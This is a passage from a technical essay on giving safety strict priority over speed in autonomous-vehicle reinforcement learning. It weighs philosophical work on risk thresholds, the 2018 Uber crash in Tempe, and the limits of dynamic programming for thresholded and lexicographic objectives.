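Philosophers have similarly argued about absolute moral rules. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such rules apply when people are unsure of the facts. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives and may or may not intend to. Someone might hold that it is always wrong to kill a person who poses a threat by accident, but accept shooting the skier if the chance that the threat is accidental is below 5%.

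Suppose two skiers each threaten a different group, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting each skier, considered separately. But shooting both carries an almost 8% chance of killing an innocent person, which is over the threshold, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to any theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. He asks what the theory should say about an action that has a probability p of violating the higher-priority requirement, and finds three possible answers:

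- Zero tolerance: any probability above zero rules the action out. Almost every action has some chance of violating almost any requirement, so the theory becomes absurdly restrictive.
- Maximal tolerance: only certainty rules the action out, and a large enough benefit can outweigh anything less. Since almost nothing is certain, the priority makes almost no difference.
- A threshold: a probability above some level t rules the action out, and a large enough benefit can outweigh a lower one. This leads to the problem of the two skiers.

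Huemer prefers to give every consideration a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, then one with probability p has weight p × W, just as a designer multiplies the crash penalty by the risk of a crash. The weight can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, and Huemer sees no clear evidence for making the priority absolute.

Thresholds also look arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden. He shows that a threshold can follow from refusing any option that another stochastically dominates. In his simplest case the threshold is 50%, which might be tolerable for a promise someone can't quite remember making but is far too high for the risk of a crash.

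Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk if their supporters borrow more from decision theory. In Smith's account of the proposal, each level of priority has its own utility, and the decision-maker ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, which can vary with the moral stakes and the time available. This method ignores the unlikely outcome itself, whereas a tolerance ignores a small difference between two actions. If the risk of a crash at a junction is one in a billion, and that is below the threshold, the car leaves the crash out of its calculation and goes.

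Smith accepts much of this but shows that the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a pile of ten million pills contains ten poisoned ones, the rest are painkillers, and the threshold is one in five million. If "taking a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, so it counts. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, so none of them counts. If each painkiller is also a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold, leaving nothing to calculate with. A car could make the same mistake by treating collisions with a van, a bus and a lorry as three separate outcomes.

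Lee-Stronach anticipated the last difficulty and suggests comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so that at least one outcome always remains. Smith replies that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which of the others count. Barrington (2022) also argues, in *Deontological decision theory*, that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it harder to decide rationally.

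Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal, rather than those that are merely improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure. If someone takes a pill at random from a pile that contains poisoned ones, picking a poisoned pill needs no such explanation, however large the pile. Unlike probability, abnormality doesn't shrink when someone divides an outcome into parts:

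abnormality of "A or B" = the smaller of the abnormality of A and the abnormality of B

If a collision with some vehicle would be quite normal, then a collision with at least one of the van, the bus and the lorry is just as normal, so the car can't ignore all three.

For a car, this would mean taking seriously the risk of pulling out at a blind junction, while ignoring the risk that a well-maintained brake fails. But the designer would need a way to measure how much explanation an event requires. Some events that seem to call for an explanation, such as another driver running a red light, are common enough that a car should prepare for them.

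### Does a limit for the whole trip help?

If the trouble is that small risks add up, the designer could limit their total, for example by using a constrained MDP to cap the expected number of crashes per trip. The car then can't take a thousand small risks just because each is negligible.

Huemer considers and rejects the same idea for moral rules. Suppose the law forbids punishing the innocent and sets a limit on the total risk of doing so. Even a court that convicts only when extremely confident will exceed the limit after enough trials. If the limit covers all courts together, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify. If it covers each jury separately, one jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

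A limit per trip has similar effects. Suppose the limit is one crash in 10,000 trips. On a trip with ten equally risky junctions, the car can accept a risk of one in 100,000 at each. On a trip with 1,000 junctions, it can accept only one in ten million. The car would therefore behave differently at the same junction depending on how far the passenger was going. If the passenger broke the long trip into a hundred short ones, the total risk allowed would rise from 0.01% to about 1%.

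A limit on risk per kilometre would remove the advantage of splitting a trip, but it wouldn't cap the total risk. Like other limits on an average, it would also let safe stretches offset dangerous ones.

The designer could instead limit the risk to each person. Huemer tests such a rule by imagining a soldier who has several ways to end a war. One has a 10.1% chance of killing a single innocent person. Another destroys one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kills a million people. A limit of 10% per person forbids the first and allows the second, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

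Suppose a car may not expose any pedestrian to more than a one-in-a-million risk of being hit. One route passes a single pedestrian, who faces a risk of 1.1 in a million. Another passes 10,000 pedestrians, who each face a risk of 0.9 in a million. The limit rules out the first route and allows the second, although the car is about 8,000 times as likely to hit someone on the second.

Limits per trip or per person can still help check a car's overall record. But they don't determine how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given risk, so they can't replace a judgement about the trade-off.

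### Capping the cost of delay

People who say that no delay could justify a crash may still accept that some delay could justify a tiny risk of one. A single reward can express this distinction if each further delay counts for less than the one before. Smith mentions this idea for headaches but doesn't adopt it. If the first headache carries a penalty of 1 point, the second adds ½, the third adds ¼ and so on, then no number of headaches reaches 2 points, the penalty for a death.

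Suppose a car loses about one point per second for short delays, but the total loss levels off and never exceeds 1,000 points. If a crash loses it ten million points, then avoiding a delay, however long, would never justify a crash risk above one in 10,000. The car would still accept a one-in-a-billion risk to save ten seconds, so it could still drive. It would also avoid the problem with ties, because even the smallest risk would lower its expected score.

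As with repeated hard stops, the state has to include the delay so far. A car that was already very late would have little reason to hurry, so the method would suit an ambulance poorly. Smith objects that the method values people's wellbeing unequally, since the last person to get a headache counts for less than the first. A cap on the combined delay of passengers on a crowded bus would have the same problem. Capping each passenger's delay separately would avoid this, but then enough delayed passengers could justify a larger risk.

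### What people prefer

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) observed that there is no consensus on how autonomous vehicles should balance their objectives, so they asked people directly. They put together 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each one. Annotators compared pairs of these drives and said which they preferred, and the researchers used the answers to evaluate a rulebook written by hand.

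Having annotators compare particular drives can show whether people rank safety strictly. If they preferred a car that passed a parked van a little too closely to one that waited behind it for several minutes, they would be trading clearance for time. But a designer learns less about risk from these comparisons, because preferring a close pass that ended safely doesn't show what chance of a collision the annotators would accept.

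More recent work looks at ordinary driving decisions. NC State (2025) announced that researchers had validated a technique for studying how people make moral decisions while driving. They hope it will provide training data for autonomous vehicles. They tested it on philosophers, whom they considered the most critical audience. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher and the study's corresponding author, points out that accidents often result from low-stakes choices, such as driving five miles an hour over the limit or failing to stop completely at a stop sign.

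Drivers who make these choices give up a little safety to save a few seconds, so they don't rank safety strictly first in practice. Their choices don't settle what a car should do, because speeding also endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk. A designer who wants to know what risk is acceptable would need to ask pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers, and to ask about probabilities rather than completed drives. US officials already assign a dollar value to small risks of death when they assess roads and railways, but that doesn't prove the public agrees with the value.

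### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how hard it can be to put safety first when a car can't reliably identify what it has detected. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vehicle didn't recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian crossing the road, and that its braking system wasn't designed to avoid an imminent collision (KPBS, 2019).

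The vehicle had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to an NTSB presentation quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the last moments. With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to swerve around what it took to be a stationary object, then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because both were known to behave erratically, so the vehicle only began to slow gradually. At 1.2 seconds before the impact it was travelling at 40 miles an hour, and it alerted the safety driver a second later.

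At that speed, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. If the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it would have slowed to about 10 miles an hour by the time it reached her.

Uber's developers may have had safety as well as comfort in mind when they disabled the system, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Fortune (2019) also reported that the safety driver was watching a video on a phone, that Uber had recently cut the number of safety drivers in each vehicle from two to one, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division.

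A strict ranking would not have avoided false alarms. Suppose a hard stop has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally serious crash from behind. A car that puts safety first should brake whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 0.5%. If it brakes when that chance is 1%, 99 out of 100 of those stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Passengers might refuse to ride in such a car, and its developers would be tempted to switch the system off.

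Better perception would have made the choice much easier. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 70 metres in four seconds. It could stop within that distance by braking at just over 2 metres per second squared, less than a third of the braking in a hard stop.

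## Can a ranked goal be learned one step at a time?

After a designer decides how far safety should outrank speed, the car still has to learn that goal. Q-learning and most related methods rely on dynamic programming, which finds the best action in the last states first and works back from there. If a car passes 20 junctions and can take three actions at each, it has about 3.5 billion possible plans, but working backwards takes only 20 comparisons of three actions.

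The shortcut is valid only if the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the car got there, or on what it would do in other states. Expected return has this property. If the car has already lost three seconds at a red light, both totals fall by 3, to an average of −17.95 for going now and −18 for waiting gently, so their order stays the same. If the car reaches the junction on half its drives, an action that is one point better there raises the average over all drives by half a point, whatever happens on the others.

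Shakerinava and colleagues proved that strict rankings of expected returns keep this property. It can fail when the designer relaxes the ranking with a threshold or a tolerance.

### Two junctions in a row

A threshold is a level of safety beyond which extra safety has no value. Suppose the designer accepts a crash risk of up to 1% for a whole trip and wants the quickest trip within that limit. The car has to cross two junctions. Going carries a 1% risk and takes 5 seconds at each junction, as before. Waiting is safe, but it takes 60 seconds at the first junction, where traffic is heavy, and the usual 15 at the second.

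| First junction | Second junction | Crash risk | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 1.99% | −9.85 |
| Go | Wait | 1% | −19.8 |
| Wait | Go | 1% | −64.95 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | −75 |

The best plan is to go at the first junction and wait at the second. But an agent that works backwards starts with the second junction. Going there meets the threshold and is quicker than waiting, so the agent plans to go. Going at the first junction as well would bring the total risk to 1.99%, above the threshold, so it plans to wait there. The two plans are equally risky, but the agent's takes about 45 seconds longer.

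The right action at the second junction depends on the risk the car took at the first. A count of past crashes wouldn't help the car choose, because every car that reaches the second junction has had none.

A tolerance causes a different error. Suppose both junctions are ordinary ones and the car treats differences in crash risk of up to 1.5 percentage points as ties. At the second junction, going ties with waiting and is quicker, so the car goes. At the first, lexicographic Q-learning estimates the risk of each action as if the car will choose the safest action afterwards. Waiting therefore appears to carry no risk and going appears to carry 1%, so they tie and the car goes there too. Its total risk is 1.99%, while waiting at both junctions would have carried none, so the difference exceeds the tolerance. Pr-IQN's safety head has the same optimistic training target.

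### Space Traders

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the threshold problem with a spaceship that delivers cargo to another planet and returns with the payment. The mission must succeed at least 88% of the time and, within that limit, take as little time as possible. On each leg the ship can take a slow safe route, a faster one with a 10% risk from pirates, or an instant teleporter that fails 15% of the time.

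The best fixed policy takes the pirate route out and the safe route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. An agent that chooses step by step takes the safe route out and the pirate route back, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units.

Ding and colleagues trained an agent on this task 20 times. It found the best policy once and the slower one 13 times. Two runs ended with a policy that succeeded only 85% of the time, because near a threshold a small error in an estimate can make an unacceptable action look acceptable. The researchers then gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which removed most of the noise. All 20 runs settled on the slower policy, so the earlier success was apparently luck.

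Ding and colleagues also tried changing the reward. In the original task, the ship earns its success point only at the end, so a running total of rewards is the same after a risky outward leg as after a safe one. They added a penalty at the moment of failure and kept a running total of expected rewards, which then included the risk already taken. With the falling learning rate, all 20 runs found the best policy. But when they added a state that delayed the penalty, the totals for ships that got through no longer included that risk, and none of 20 runs found the best policy.

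Another version of the agent estimated what happened on missions that never reached its current state. This version found the best policy in 15 of 20 runs and missed the 88% requirement in the other five. The agent needs such information because the requirement applies to the average over all missions. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that an agent can't choose correctly from its own state and history alone, since whether a risk is acceptable in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes elsewhere.

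### An agent that stops beside its goal

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which filters actions using either a fixed threshold or a tolerance, can fail to learn a ranked goal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) show in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even without chance events.

Their agent moves through a small maze. Its first objective is to reach a goal square, which gives a reward R, and its second is to avoid bad squares. With discounting, only the last move into the goal is worth the full R. If the threshold is R, the agent therefore considers only distance until the last move and takes the shortest path to the goal, which crosses the bad squares. Without discounting, every move meets the threshold because the agent could always reach the goal later, so it never has a reason to go there.

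A tolerance doesn't solve this. If γ is 0.99, going around the bad squares adds two steps and loses about 2% of R, while standing beside the goal for one more step loses 1%. Any tolerance wide enough to allow the detour therefore also allows the agent to stand still, and it can make the same choice at every later step and never reach the goal. A tolerance that allows only the detour exists if γ is below about 0.62, but then a reward ten steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

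Tercan and Prabhu tried training the agent on the actions it would really take, instead of assuming that it would head straight for the goal afterwards. The policy then kept alternating between entering the goal and standing still. If the agent plans to enter the goal on its next move, standing still once looks acceptable, so it switches to standing still. It then never reaches the goal, so the estimated value of standing still falls below the threshold and the agent switches back.

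### Adjusting the whole policy

Their main alternative, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm, avoids values for individual states. It adjusts the whole policy using the returns from complete episodes:

1. For each objective, it estimates the change to the policy network that would raise the return fastest. This direction is the objective's gradient.
2. It picks the most important objective that is still below its threshold.
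3. It starts from that objective's gradient and bends it until it lies within a set angle of the gradient of every more important objective.
4. It changes the policy a little in that direction, or stops if no such direction exists.

An angle just under 90 degrees protects the higher objectives if the steps are small enough, but at exactly 90 degrees a step of any size could make them worse. Tercan and Prabhu prove that small enough steps never lower a more important objective. Their proof assumes that each objective is a concave function of the policy's parameters, with no local peaks below its maximum, and this assumption rarely holds for neural networks.

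In a maze where avoiding bad squares came first and finishing quickly came second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad squares second, only 4 of 10 did. Both results are low for such small mazes, but thresholded Q-learning can't solve either task. The researchers used one of the simplest policy-gradient methods and expect more stable ones to do better.

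*LPPG-RL* criticizes this algorithm because its thresholds must suit the scale of the rewards, and setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. The method in *LPPG-RL* also projects gradients, but it balances the objectives' progress automatically.

### What a distribution adds

An agent that learns whole return distributions has more information than one that learns averages, so it might seem able to use dynamic programming for more goals. Marthe and colleagues prove that it can't, at least when drives have a fixed maximum length and no discounting. Among measures that change only slightly when the distribution changes slightly, the ones that dynamic programming can optimise exactly give the same order as the average or as an exponential utility:

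value = (1/k) × ln(average of e^(k × return))

A negative k makes the agent cautious, a positive k makes it seek risk, and as k approaches zero the formula approaches the ordinary average. Past rewards don't change how the options rank, because they multiply every option's exponential average by the same factor.

The proof uses two properties that any such measure needs. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which keeps the best action in one possible next state from depending on what happens in the others. CVaR and quantiles don't satisfy this axiom. The second is that adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference, so that the best action doesn't depend on past rewards.

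An exponential utility can make the car much more careful without changing the crash penalty. With k at −0.01 and a crash at −1000, going at the junction has a value of about −540, and the gentle wait has a value of −15. The car would wait whenever the crash risk was above about one in 200,000, while an agent that used the average would accept a risk of up to 1.005%. Safety is still not ranked strictly first, because the car would go whenever the risk was below its break-even level.

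The rule that ranked actions by their chance of a return below −500 lacks the second property if delays can be long. Suppose the car has already lost 490 seconds. Waiting gently would bring its total to −505, which is low enough to be treated as a crash under the rule, while going has a 99% chance of finishing at −495. Going is therefore safer when the rule is applied to the total return, even though waiting is safer when it is applied only to the return from the junction onward.

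Learning a distribution lets an agent estimate measures such as CVaR for a policy it already has. Marthe and colleagues prove that with N quantiles, H steps and returns that span Δ points, the error in the average of the worst tenth of returns is at most 10 × H × Δ/(2N). For a ten-step drive with a span of 1,000 points and 200 quantiles, the limit is 250 points, more than twice the size of the CVaR of −104.5 for going at the junction. In their experiment, the actual error was roughly a fifth of the limit.

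With discounting, exponential utilities work only if the agent changes k at every step, so its policy depends on the time as well as the state.

### Remembering the rewards so far

When the right action depends on past rewards, the designer can add those rewards to the state. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver crossing a country on toll roads, whose employer refunds tolls within a fixed budget. The driver therefore wants the most enjoyable trip that stays within the budget. If the state includes the money left as well as the current city, a single reward at the end of the trip can express this goal, and ordinary Q-learning applies.

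*R2L* (2025) does the same for the chance that a return exceeds a threshold. After each reward, the agent subtracts that reward from the threshold and looks for the best chance of exceeding what remains. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks the largest single cost on a route first, so the agent's state includes the largest cost so far.

Ávila Pires and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They call the running total the agent's stock and update it after every reward:

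new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ puts past rewards on the scale of the present step, so the agent can add them to future returns. The designer chooses the initial stock. At the junction, with no discounting, an initial stock of 500 moves the threshold from −500 to zero. After a delay of 490 seconds, the stock is 10, and the agent can see that another 15 seconds of delay would take it below zero.

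The agent learns a return distribution for each combination of state, stock and action, and ranks actions by the distribution of stock plus future return. Dynamic programming then works if the goal meets certain conditions:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is also at least as good when chance decides the starting point.
- Indifference to discounting: multiplying all the totals by γ doesn't reverse the order of two options.
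- For drives of unlimited length with discounting, a small change in the distribution must change the goal's score by no more than a proportionate amount.

The first two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when drives have a maximum length. Ávila Pires and colleagues don't know whether the third is necessary, but they show what can go wrong without it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the other does nothing, and the goal is to maximize the chance of a positive return. Doing nothing once is harmless, because the discounted reward will still be positive later. The agent can therefore put off the rewarding action at every step and may never take it.

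### Testing a strict ranking against the conditions

Suppose the designer ranks policies by crash probability and uses average return only to break ties. If one policy ranks at least as high as another in both light and heavy traffic, it also ranks at least as high in a mix of the two. Its crash probability is no higher in either kind of traffic, so if it is lower in one, it is lower overall. If the crash probabilities are equal in both, the policy's average return must be at least as high in both, and therefore at least as high overall.

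Without discounting, the second condition holds automatically, so dynamic programming can find the best policy for drives with a maximum length. The theorem of Ávila Pires and colleagues covers only goals that assign one number to each distribution, and a strict ranking can't be expressed that way. But working backwards requires only an order, because if the agent replaces each continuation with one that ranks at least as high, the whole policy also ranks at least as high.

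If the stock makes zero the threshold for a crash, multiplying a total by γ never moves it across the threshold, so the ranking can meet the second condition. But discounting can shrink the penalty for a late crash so much that the total stays above zero, and the ranking then treats the drive as safe, which the designer didn't intend. The ranking fails the third condition because a small drop in return across the threshold can change a drive from safe to crashed.

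A ranking that treats every crash risk up to 0.5% as equally good fails the first condition. Suppose half of all drives carry an unavoidable risk of 0.8%. On the others, the car can choose a quick route with a 0.5% risk or a slow route with none. Considered alone, those drives favor the quick route, because both routes are within the threshold. Over all drives, however, the quick route gives an average risk of 0.65%, which is above the threshold, while the slow route gives 0.4%, which is within it. Stock can't fix this, because it records only what has happened on the current drive.

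A driver can stay within a toll budget by checking how much money is left, but a car has no similar way to track a limit on crash probability. When a risky crossing ends safely, the car observes nothing that shows how much of the limit it used.

### Turning a limit into a shortfall

Ávila Pires and colleagues handle a requirement such as "the return must be at least −500" by minimising the average shortfall, which is how far returns fall below the target on average. A policy that always meets the requirement has a shortfall of zero, and the method can find such a policy if one exists. At the junction, going has a 1% chance of missing the target by 500 points, so its average shortfall is 5, while waiting has no shortfall.

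To pursue speed as well, the designer multiplies the shortfall by a weight and subtracts the result from the speed score. This brings back a problem with weighted sums, because the weight has to be larger when crashes are rarer. But the designer can apply the requirement to a total over the drive, such as the number of hard stops, without a separate design for each case.

Tests of the approach on small grids used DηN, an agent that adds stock to QR-DQN. In one test, the agent had to collect a set amount of reward and finish quickly, with a weight of 50 on any shortfall. It learned the right general behaviour but not the best policy. When the target was 1 point, it fell short by 0.2 points on average and took an average of 11.6 steps, while the best policy needed at most 8.

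In other tests, the researchers made the same trained agent more or less cautious by changing only its initial stock. This worked because they had trained it with many different starting values, so the flexibility requires more varied experience. Discounting also caused a problem, because each division by γ makes a negative stock more negative. In some runs, the stock eventually fell so low that no future reward could make up for it, and the agent then chose at random.

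### A car that needs its reward on the road

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, because after training it can choose actions from the state alone. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose state includes the total of its past rewards still needs rewards after training, to keep that total up to date.

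In their example, an agent has two objectives and has to maximize the lower of its two scores. Its first step gives 4 points to one objective, at random, and none to the other. Its second step lets it give 4 points to whichever objective it chooses. If it can see the first reward, it gives the points to the other objective, and the lower score is always 4. If it can't, it chooses wrongly half the time, and the lower score averages 2.

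The designer could train a model to predict the missing rewards. But the model would predict the first step's average reward, 2 points for each objective, which never occurs. An agent trained on real rewards would never have seen that total, and no policy could use it to tell which objective is behind. Suppose the agent has another route that always gives 3 points to each objective. An agent trained with the predicted rewards from the start would learn to take it and score 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that, if the real rewards won't be available after training, designers train the policy on the model's predictions as well.

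With a clock and an accelerometer, a car could easily keep totals of its delay and hard braking, and so limit the number of hard stops on a trip. Clearance is harder to measure because the car has only its own estimates on the road, whereas a simulator provides the exact distance to every pedestrian. If the car passes too close to a cyclist it didn't detect, its total doesn't change, and it continues as though it had taken no risk. Training on the simulator's exact distances would leave the policy unprepared for missed detections, so the designer should pass the simulated scene through the same sensors and software that the car will use.

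A car that keeps a total of the risks it has taken also needs a model that estimates the risk of each action while it drives, because no sensor can show after a safe crossing whether the risk was 1% or one in a million. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which keeps adjusting the crash penalty after training, needs a continuing measure of safety. If that measure misses dangerous events, the penalty falls and the car takes more risks.

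Ranking crash probability strictly above average delay avoids these requirements if the agent learns a separate crash signal. Past delays add the same amount to every option, and a crash ends the drive, so the car needs no running total. It still has to recognise the cyclist to choose a safe action, but it doesn't need a reliable record of every cyclist it has passed.
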